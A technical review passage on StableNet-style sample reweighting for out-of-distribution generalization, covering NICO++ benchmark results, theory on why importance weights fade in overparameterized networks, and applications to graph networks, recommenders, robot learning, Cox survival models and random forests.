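The largest later comparison is in *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a dataset of about 232,000 photographs in 80 categories. All the categories share ten contexts, and each has ten more of its own. The researchers tested StableNet with ResNet-50, a larger network. Several of them, including the first author, also developed StableNet, so this is not an independent test.

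| Test on NICO++ | Ordinary training | StableNet | Best method | Trained on the test contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, first split | 77.62 | 78.84 | 79.50 (SWAD) | 85.53 |
| Classic, second split | 79.08 | 80.15 | 80.67 (EoA) | 86.29 |
| Flexible, random | 74.19 | 77.37 | 77.37 (StableNet) | 84.60 |
| Flexible, compositional | 78.01 | 78.19 | 79.62 (EoA) | 86.18 |

StableNet ranked fifth of 16 methods in one of the two classic tests and third in the other. SWAD and EoA, which each beat it in one or both tests, average the network's parameters over the course of training and do not try to remove correlations.

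We can learn more about how StableNet works from the two flexible tests. In the random version, a context could appear with one category in training and another in the test, so a network that associated the context with the first category would make mistakes. The compositional version removed this kind of link for the dominant contexts. StableNet beat ordinary training by 3.2 points in the random version and 0.2 in the compositional version, so it helped mainly when there was a misleading correlation to remove.

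StableNet's accuracy was more stable than ordinary training's in the first classic split but less stable in the second. In the first, the standard deviation across the four test contexts was 2.18 points for StableNet and 3.05 for ordinary training. In the second, it was 2.27 for StableNet, the highest of all 16 methods, and 1.61 for ordinary training.

In the NICO++ paper, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much results vary between random seeds. On PACS, the standard deviation was 1.25 points for StableNet and 0.81 for RSC. RSC's lead of 0.46 points in the classic PACS test of 2021 is therefore too small to show that RSC is better, particularly as that table took the figures for StableNet's rivals from their own papers.

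The same paper argues that PACS and VLCS are poor tests because the rule linking pictures to labels differs too much between environments. The researchers trained one network on some environments and another on the rest, then measured how much the two networks' labels disagreed. The lower of the two disagreement scores was 0.43 for PACS, 0.30 for VLCS and 0.15 for NICO++. But a network trained on photographs may mislabel a sketch of a dog that any person would recognise, so the score reflects both real changes in labelling and errors on unfamiliar pictures.

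There is little evidence from independent research groups. *Domain Decorrelation with Potential Energy Ranking* (2022) lists StableNet at 59.76% on NICO and its own method at 62.62%. Its figures for StableNet and five other methods match those in the 2021 paper to the second decimal place, so they seem to come from that paper rather than from new runs. A new run would be more useful because StableNet's results vary from run to run.

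### Pretraining and newer methods

On PACS and VLCS, every network in the 2021 tests started from parameters trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each network had therefore been trained on many objects and backgrounds before the tests began. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) therefore recommends pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all, and testing on several environments. StableNet's NICO result meets the first recommendation because the networks in that test started from random parameters.

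Pretraining can matter much more than the choice between training methods. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), a ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 36.3% accuracy on PACS and 55.2% on VLCS. A version of CLIP, which is trained to match web images with text, reached 94.3% and 82.3%. The two networks also have different designs, so pretraining doesn't explain the whole gap. On the part of PACS that pretraining had covered well, a model with no training on the task got 8,410 of 8,621 pictures right, while one trained to handle new environments got 8,301. When the starting model is this good, PACS leaves little room to show the benefit of a method like StableNet.

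Even with conventional networks, ordinary training is hard to improve on. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% accuracy on PACS for ordinary training. Invariant risk minimisation and two methods that match features across environments did slightly worse. SAGM, the best of the established methods it lists, reached 86.4%.

Much of the recent work starts from CLIP, including *CoDoL* (2025) and *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026). The second method corrects CLIP's features and predictions without further training but, unlike StableNet, it needs unlabelled images from the test environment.

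Research on sample weights also continues, though usually with more information about environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) uses NICO to compare methods that infer the environments. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes StableNet as related work, but its own method gives difficult examples more weight within each known or inferred environment and penalises relations that change between environments.

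In one study's hardest simulated test, a misleading correlation reversed and the features became noisier. Accuracy on the worst group was 68.4% when the weights applied to both the prediction loss and the penalty, and 60.5% when they applied only to the prediction loss. Weighting only the prediction loss also reduced the effective sample size to 8% of the data, compared with 70% when both were weighted. StableNet also weights only the prediction loss, but it chooses the weights to reduce dependence between features, so the result does not apply to it directly.

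### Why the weights can stop mattering

Sample weights influence where a misspecified linear model makes its unavoidable errors. But a deep network can often classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) asked whether weights still affect such a network.

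A logistic regression with two training examples shows the problem. Let there be a positive example at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1, with weights of 16 and 1. The model's score is a·x + b, and the boundary between the two predictions is at x = −b/a. Once the model classifies both examples well, their weighted losses are approximately

16·e^−(a + b) for the positive example and e^−(a − b) for the negative one

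For any given slope a, the total is smallest when the two losses are equal, which gives b = ½·ln 16 = 1.39. But a has no best value, because a steeper slope always reduces both losses. Training therefore keeps raising a while b stays near 1.39, and the boundary at −1.39/a moves towards zero. With equal weights, the boundary is at zero from the start.

This happens slowly because the slope grows only with the logarithm of training time. If both parameters start at zero and time is the number of steps multiplied by a small step size, the boundary is at −0.33 at time 10, −0.15 at time 1,000 and −0.09 at time 1,000,000.

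With more inputs, the limit is the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. It depends on where the examples are but not on their weights. If the two classes overlapped, the loss would have a minimum at a finite slope, and the weights would have a lasting effect.

Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting also fades in real networks. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of pictures classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture, though this figure was raised by taking a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting.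 Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. Mislabelling 5% of the training pictures made little difference, because the network could memorise those too.

### Weights that change during training

StableNet updates its weights for every batch, so a result for fixed weights might not apply to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) also covers changing weights. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) The paper's analysis includes any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the examples and reduces the weighted loss, as StableNet does.

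In a linear model with squared error, each step of gradient descent changes the coefficients by a weighted sum of the training examples' input vectors. If the model has more inputs than examples and those vectors are linearly independent, only one set of coefficients reachable by such steps fits every example exactly. The weights therefore don't affect the final coefficients, provided the training error goes to zero, though they do affect the steps taken to reach them. In a demonstration with six images of digits and 784 inputs, ordinary training, fixed weights and adaptive weights all converged to the same coefficients.

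For classification, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the weights stay above some positive level, the training error goes to zero, and the direction of the coefficients converges, then the limit is the max-margin direction. They also extend the regression result to very wide neural networks.

A penalty on squared coefficients prevents an exact fit, but it has to be large. Return to the pictures of dogs and water, where independence requires weights of 0.625 for the common kinds and 2.5 for the rare ones. Add an input for each training picture that is 1 for that picture and 0 for all others, so that a linear model can memorise it. Let r be the error that the shared features leave on a picture, q its sample weight and μ the strength of the penalty. The model minimises

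Σ q·(r − c)² + μ·(sum of all squared coefficients)

where c is the coefficient of the picture's own input. The best c is r·q/(q + μ). Substituting it and dividing by μ leaves a problem for the shared features alone, in which each picture's squared error r² has the weight

q/(q + μ)

Without the sample weights having changed at all, this approaches 1 for every picture as μ goes to zero.

| Penalty μ | Influence of a rare picture relative to a common one | Part of r still unfitted, common picture | Part of r still unfitted, rare picture |
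|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 14% | 4% |
| 1 | 1.86 | 62% | 29% |
| 10 | 3.40 | 94% | 80% |

Getting close to the intended ratio of 4 requires a penalty that stops the model from memorising most of what the shared features miss. Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this for wide networks trained with squared error. If the training error with the penalty is below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε.

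### Whether StableNet escapes the problem

Zhang and colleagues trained StableNet for only 30 epochs on PACS, VLCS and MNIST-M and 60 on NICO. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, some image networks took up to 200 epochs to settle, and a language model with extreme weights took more than 100, so StableNet may stop while its sample weights still affect the model. If so, the number of epochs partly determines how strongly the weights act, and there is no obvious principle for choosing it. Zhai and colleagues say that early stopping helps reweighting on some easy tasks, but that existing methods still did not significantly improve on ordinary training in real applications.

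StableNet also penalises the network's squared parameters, with a strength of 0.0005 on the three photograph and drawing collections and 0.001 on MNIST-M. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty of 0.001 restored some of the sample weights' influence, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values within each batch, also seems to help. Their residual networks still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs when they used it, but the effect disappeared without it. ResNet-18 normally includes batch normalisation, and so does the small MNIST-M network. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the size of the restored effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

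The weights might also influence which features the network learns. The theorems of Zhai and colleagues concern linear models with fixed features and very wide networks, which behave almost like such models. In StableNet, the features and weights change together. Weights that discourage the use of water early in training might lead the network to develop better dog features, and these could remain after the weights have stopped affecting the final layer. Learning the weights alongside the model does not guarantee this, though. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extends its analysis of the fading effect to weights optimised as part of the model.

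The NICO experiments show that StableNet's weights still had some influence. The version that removed only linear correlation did worse than the full method after the same training, and the two differ only in how they choose the weights. The NICO networks started from random parameters, so they learned all their features under the weights, whereas the features for PACS and VLCS came from ImageNet. However, comparing StableNet's gains over the plain network across these datasets does not show that the weights shaped the features. At a ratio of 5:1:1, the gain was larger on NICO (8.1 points) than on PACS or VLCS, but in the flexible tests at 2:1:1 it was 9.9 points on PACS and 12.8 on VLCS.

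Training StableNet for several hundred epochs would test whether its advantage fades. Applying the weights only to the final layer of an ordinary network, with its features frozen, would show how much of the gain comes from better features. Shuffling the learned weights among the images would keep the weights just as uneven but destroy their link to the features. If the gain remained after shuffling, decorrelation could not be the cause.

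Discarding examples avoids the problem because it changes which examples the boundary has to separate. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of a class clearly changed the network's predictions, while reweighting the class did not. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes ordinary training on a subset with equal numbers from each group as a surprisingly strong baseline.

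This approach needs group labels and can discard a lot of data. Blond men make up 1% of the celebrity portraits used in that paper, so four equal groups can contain at most 4% of the data. In the dogs and water example, an equal subset would keep 40% of the pictures, whereas the independence weights give an effective sample size of 64% of the full set.

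## Graphs, survival data and other uses

StableNet's procedure needs only a list of features for each example and a prediction loss that accepts sample weights. Researchers have applied it to data about molecules, patients, shoppers and robots. In each case they had to choose which variables the weights should make independent, and their choices range from blood measurements to numbers inside a neural network.

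### Molecules and other graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's features using those of its neighbours, then combines all the nodes' features into one list of numbers, the graph vector. Chemists often need predictions for molecules whose scaffold, or core framework, differs from those in the training data. If most of the active molecules in the training data share a scaffold, the network may predict activity from the scaffold itself.

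*OOD-GNN* treats every coordinate of the graph vector as a feature and otherwise follows StableNet closely. The vectors have up to 300 coordinates, which form up to 44,850 pairs, while a batch has at most 256 graphs, so the weights can remove only part of the dependence, as with StableNet.

The table shows results averaged over ten runs. GIN is the graph network that OOD-GNN builds on. The first four rows give accuracy and the last two give AUC, both in per cent.

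| Test | GIN | Best rival | OOD-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting triangles in larger graphs | 22.2 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs, with added noise | 27.9 | 27.9 | 31.5 |
| Larger proteins (D&D200) | 43.0 | 54.3 | 60.3 |
| Larger networks of research collaborators | 55.5 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| HIV inhibitors with new scaffolds | 75.6 | 79.1 | 79.5 |
| BACE inhibitors with new scaffolds | 73.0 | 79.2 | 81.3 |

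OOD-GNN had the best average on every data set in the paper, but some of its leads over the next-best method were much smaller than the variation between runs. On the collaborator networks, for example, the lead was 0.2 points and the standard deviation was 1.8.

The largest gain over GIN, 17.3 points, is also the hardest to explain, because reweighting small proteins cannot show how large ones behave. The training proteins had 30 to 200 nodes, and the test proteins had 201 to 5,748.

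### Decorrelating clusters instead of coordinates

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing Graph Neural Networks on Out-Of-Distribution Graphs*, argue that reweighting should not treat each coordinate separately. For example, the nitrogen and oxygen atoms of an NO₂ group always act together, so the weights should not be chosen to make the coordinates that describe them independent. Their method, StableGNN, sorts the nodes of each graph into about seven clusters and represents each cluster with its own vector. It then chooses weights that reduce the dependence between clusters, without targeting the dependence between coordinates within a cluster. Seven clusters form only 21 pairs, so it is practical to use HSIC, the kernel measure that StableNet replaced with random cosines.

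The researchers first tested StableGNN on artificial graphs, where the task was to detect a house-shaped group of nodes. In training, they added a star-shaped group to between 60% and 90% of the graphs with a house, but to only 25% in the test. At 90%, a standard graph network reached 69.7% accuracy, and StableGNN built on the same network reached 76.4%. Some of this gain may come from StableGNN's clustering rather than its reweighting, because the standard network had neither. They also chose the best training epoch using validation graphs in which the star was less common than in training, which gave every method some information about a second environment.

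A comparison on real molecules measures the effect of each of the two changes separately. The table gives the average score over six data sets with yes-or-no labels, five scored by AUC and one by accuracy.

| Network | No weights | Weights decorrelate coordinates | Weights decorrelate clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, a standard graph network | 76.3 | 76.0 | – |
| The same network with clustering | 76.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 |

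On average, decorrelating single coordinates did not help with either network, while decorrelating clusters added 1.7 points. The gain is less certain on individual data sets because each result averages only four runs, and the standard error for StableGNN reaches 4 points on one data set.

This conflicts with the results for OOD-GNN, which decorrelates single coordinates and reports large gains on several of the same data sets. OOD-GNN also uses a different graph network, a more flexible final classifier and saved sets from earlier batches. Any of these might explain the different results, but neither paper tests the other's method.

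The printed formula for StableGNN's weights is also flawed. It multiplies each graph's cluster vectors by the graph's weight and then calculates HSIC as if all graphs counted equally, so a weight of zero moves a graph to the origin instead of removing it. The earlier example of dogs and water shows the effect, with presence coded as 1, absence as −1 and a Gaussian kernel of width 1. The formula gives 0.067 for equal weights and 0.083 for the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 that make the two features independent, so the correct weights score worse. If the common kinds of picture share one weight and the rare kinds another, the score is lowest at weights of about 0.93 and 1.3, which reduce the correlation only from 0.6 to about 0.5. If the code follows the formula, something other than independence probably produced much of StableGNN's gain.

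*A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024) reports the criticism that OOD-GNN and StableGNN remove too many dependencies and leave too small an effective sample. *Learning to Reweight for Graph Neural Network* (2023) tries to preserve more of the sample by applying the decorrelation between groups described earlier for tables to the coordinates of the graph vector.

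### Shoppers with several interests

Many recommendation systems represent each user by several vectors, one per interest. If a shop usually displays dog and cat products together, its records will link the two interests, and the system may recommend dog products because of a user's interest in cats. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* introduces DESMIL, which learns weights to reduce the HSIC between each pair of a user's interest vectors. DESMIL performed best with two interests per user on the three public data sets, which leaves only one pair to decorrelate, and with six on a data set from a commercial app.

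DESMIL's printed formula also multiplies the vectors by the weight, and the paper does not require the weights to average 1. The dependence loss can then fall simply because all the weights shrink. The weights learned from the book data are consistent with this, since most were between 0.8 and 1 and some were near zero. DESMIL may therefore work mainly by giving less weight to users whose interest vectors are strongly related, instead of creating a weighted population in which interests are independent.

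The researchers measured recall, the share of a user's later choices that appear among the top recommendations. With 20 recommendations, DESMIL's recall was 7.52% on Amazon book reviews, compared with 5.92% for the best competing method. It was 15.76% against 15.46% on films and television, and 8.41% against 7.23% on the app's data, which covered 5.9 million users.

These figures come from a test that split the data by user, with training and test records from overlapping periods. Stable learning should help least in such a test, because the links between interests have had little time to change. The gain might come from less overfitting. In ComiRec, a comparison model that does not reweight samples, the dependence between interests kept rising after recall on the validation data had peaked, while DESMIL kept the dependence lower and could be trained for longer.

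In a second test, closer to the intended use, the researchers trained on the first half of each user's history and predicted later choices, with five different cut-off points. DESMIL had higher recall than ComiRec and another strong method, CauseRec, on all four data sets.

### Robots that learn from images

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that grasps objects. If heavier objects tend to be on lower shelves, the robot may learn to adjust its grip to the shelf's height instead of the object's weight.

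Their goal differs from that of earlier methods because the agent may need the feature that changes. A robot with a longer arm should move differently, so the weights are meant to help the agent learn the arm's effect separately from the effects of everything else in the picture.

The method compresses each image into a list of features and measures dependence with random cosines, using the same printed formula as StableNet. It then adds two steps:

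1. Train a classifier to recognise which training environment an image came from, and calculate how strongly its output responds to each feature.
2. Turn these responses into priorities that add up to 1, and multiply the dependence score of each pair of features by both of their priorities.

The agent then learns its actions from the weighted images. Unlike StableNet, the method needs images from several environments, each labeled with its environment.

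If one feature has a priority of 0.9 and nine others share the remaining 0.1 equally, each pair that includes the first feature counts 81 times as much as a pair that does not. This focuses the weights on the feature that changes. The formula is less suitable when two features change. If each has a priority of 0.45 and eight others share the remaining 0.1 equally, the pair of changing features counts 36 times as much as a pair with one changing and one steady feature, even though the method was designed to separate changing features from steady ones.

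Huang and colleagues tested simulated robots on five tasks, such as walking and spinning an object, with five random seeds. The table shows the sum of the average rewards over the five tasks. The best competing method in all three tests was AMBS, which learns image features that are unaffected by distractions.

| Change in the test environment | AMBS | Saliency-guided decorrelation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
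| New background videos | 3,735 | 3,930 | 5% |
| Robot dimensions within the training range | 1,976 | 2,273 | 15% |
| Robot dimensions outside the training range | 1,858 | 2,253 | 21% |

The larger gains for changed robots make sense, because a method that ignores whatever changes will also ignore useful information about the robot's body. Further tests on a running robot isolate the effect of the weights, which the comparison with AMBS does not. Performance was worst without decorrelation, better with linear decorrelation and best with the full method. Removing the priorities also reduced the reward substantially.

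### Survival times

Survival analysis predicts the time until an event such as death, often from studies in which many patients are still alive at the end. The standard model is Cox regression, which describes the hazard, the rate of death at time t among patients who are still alive:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(β·x)

Here x lists a patient's measurements and h₀(t) is a baseline rate that all patients share. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2024) extend stable learning to this model in *Stable Cox regression for survival analysis under distribution shifts*. Each input can be a measured quantity, such as age or protein level, so an analyst can make the columns of the original table independent, as in linear stable learning.

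The squared error has to change, because the survival time of a living patient is unknown. A weighted Cox regression instead compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk at that moment. It chooses β to maximise

Σ wᵢ · [β·xᵢ − log Σⱼ wⱼ · exp(β·xⱼ)]

where the first sum runs over the deaths and the second over the patients still at risk. Weights that depend only on the inputs need no survival times, so the analyst can learn them from all patients, including those still alive.

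To see why the weights help, let S be a blood marker that is low (−1), normal (0) or high (1), and let V be related to it as in the three-valued example. The death rate is 0.1 per year for patients with a normal marker and 0.3 for those with a low or high one, whatever the value of V. In the training data, 89% of patients with V = 1 have an abnormal marker, compared with 33% of those with V = −1. Their initial death rates are therefore 0.278 and 0.167 per year, a ratio of 1.67. Low and high values of S have the same effect, which a Cox regression on S and V cannot represent, so it gives V a positive coefficient. In a hospital where the relation between S and V is swapped, the ratio is 0.6, and V's coefficient has the wrong sign.

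SRDO's weights make two thirds of the patients abnormal in both groups, so both death rates start at 0.233. The rates stay equal because deaths depend only on S, which keeps V independent of S among the survivors. The patients who die at any moment therefore have the same average V as those still at risk, so V's coefficient is zero with unlimited data, even though the model's estimate of S's effect is wrong.

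This argument requires stronger assumptions than the theorem for linear regression does. S must determine the whole distribution of survival times, not just the average. Patients also must not leave the study for reasons that involve S and V in combination. If patients with both an abnormal marker and V = 1 are especially likely to move to another hospital, S and V become dependent again among those who remain.

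A change in the baseline rate h₀(t) between hospitals is less serious, because it makes predicted survival times wrong but doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients by risk.

The loss of effective sample size may matter more in survival analysis than in other applications, because the precision of a Cox regression depends mainly on the number of deaths. A study of 500 patients might record only 60 deaths. If weighting reduces the effective sample size by a third, the coefficients are about as precise as they would be with 40 deaths.

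### Credit for a neighbour's effect

Fröhlich and colleagues built their one-feature-at-a-time weights into a random forest to stop a feature from receiving credit for the effects of features correlated with it. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data in two at some value of one feature. The modified forest calculates separate weights for each candidate feature, then compares possible splits by how much each reduces the weighted error.

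The analyst sets a minimum effective sample size, which was 25% of the data in the main tests. If the weights would push the effective sample size below this minimum, the algorithm caps the largest weights and spreads the excess evenly over the other examples. A higher minimum usually improves prediction on data like the training data, while a lower one removes more of the correlation between features and makes the importance scores more reliable.

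In one simulation with 100 features, the outcome was X₁ + X₂ plus noise. X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.4 with each other. An irrelevant feature, X₃, had a correlation of 0.8 with each of them and therefore 0.96 with their sum. The researchers scored each ranking of the features by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 when all the relevant features rank first.

| Type of feature | Examples | Ordinary forest | Weighted forest |
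|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible values | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Three possible values | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 |
| Normally distributed | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 |
| Normally distributed | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 |

A ranking that puts X₃ first, followed by X₁ and X₂, scores 0.417. The ordinary forest evidently made this mistake in almost every run, and ten times as much data did not help. With 5,000 examples and three-valued features, the weights almost always corrected it.

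The weights probably helped less with normally distributed features because the ideal weights have an infinite mean square when the correlation is this strong. The minimum effective sample size then stops the algorithm from removing all the dependence.

Better rankings also made predictions more stable. With normally distributed features and 5,000 examples, the forest predicted 0.668 of the outcome's variation on new data with independent features, up from 0.445. On data like the training data, the share was almost unchanged, at 0.885 and 0.888. Fröhlich and colleagues found little difference between the forests when each correlated group had only one relevant feature, since no irrelevant feature could then stand in for two relevant ones.

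### Measured quantities and learned coordinates

Weights that make blood pressure independent of age have a clear meaning, and a doctor can check the result by comparing blood pressure across the weighted age groups. These inputs also stay the same throughout training, whereas the coordinates of a graph vector change as the network learns. A single coordinate may combine several parts of a molecule, like the features that mixed dog and water.

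The comparison between coordinates and clusters supports this concern, since the weights helped only when they acted on clusters, which are closer to recognisable parts of a molecule. But the clusters are also learned, and they could have worked better because there are far fewer of them, with 21 pairs to decorrelate instead of thousands.

Decorrelation can also be difficult when the variables are measured directly. Huang and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm described by ten known quantities, including the mass of the object it picked up. Weighting the samples to remove every correlation had limited success, because the correlations were strong and there was little data. Focusing on mass, which differed between environments, reduced its correlations with the other quantities much more.

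The type of model may matter as much as the type of variable. Fröhlich and colleagues also applied their weights to a neural network with 1,000 measured features. They chose one feature at a time and drew each training batch in proportion to that feature's weights. The importance scores improved slightly for all three simulated outcomes. On data with independent features, however, the share of variation explained rose for only one outcome, from 0.128 to 0.138, and fell for the other two, from 0.409 to 0.399 and from 0.106 to 0.068.

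The best position for a single split in a decision tree depends heavily on the example weights because a split is a very simple model. A large neural network is less sensitive to them. The network's settings were also untuned, and it used different simulated data from the forest, so the two results are not directly comparable. Training both models on the same measured features, and then on features that a network has learned from them, would show how much of the difference comes from the variables and how much from the model.
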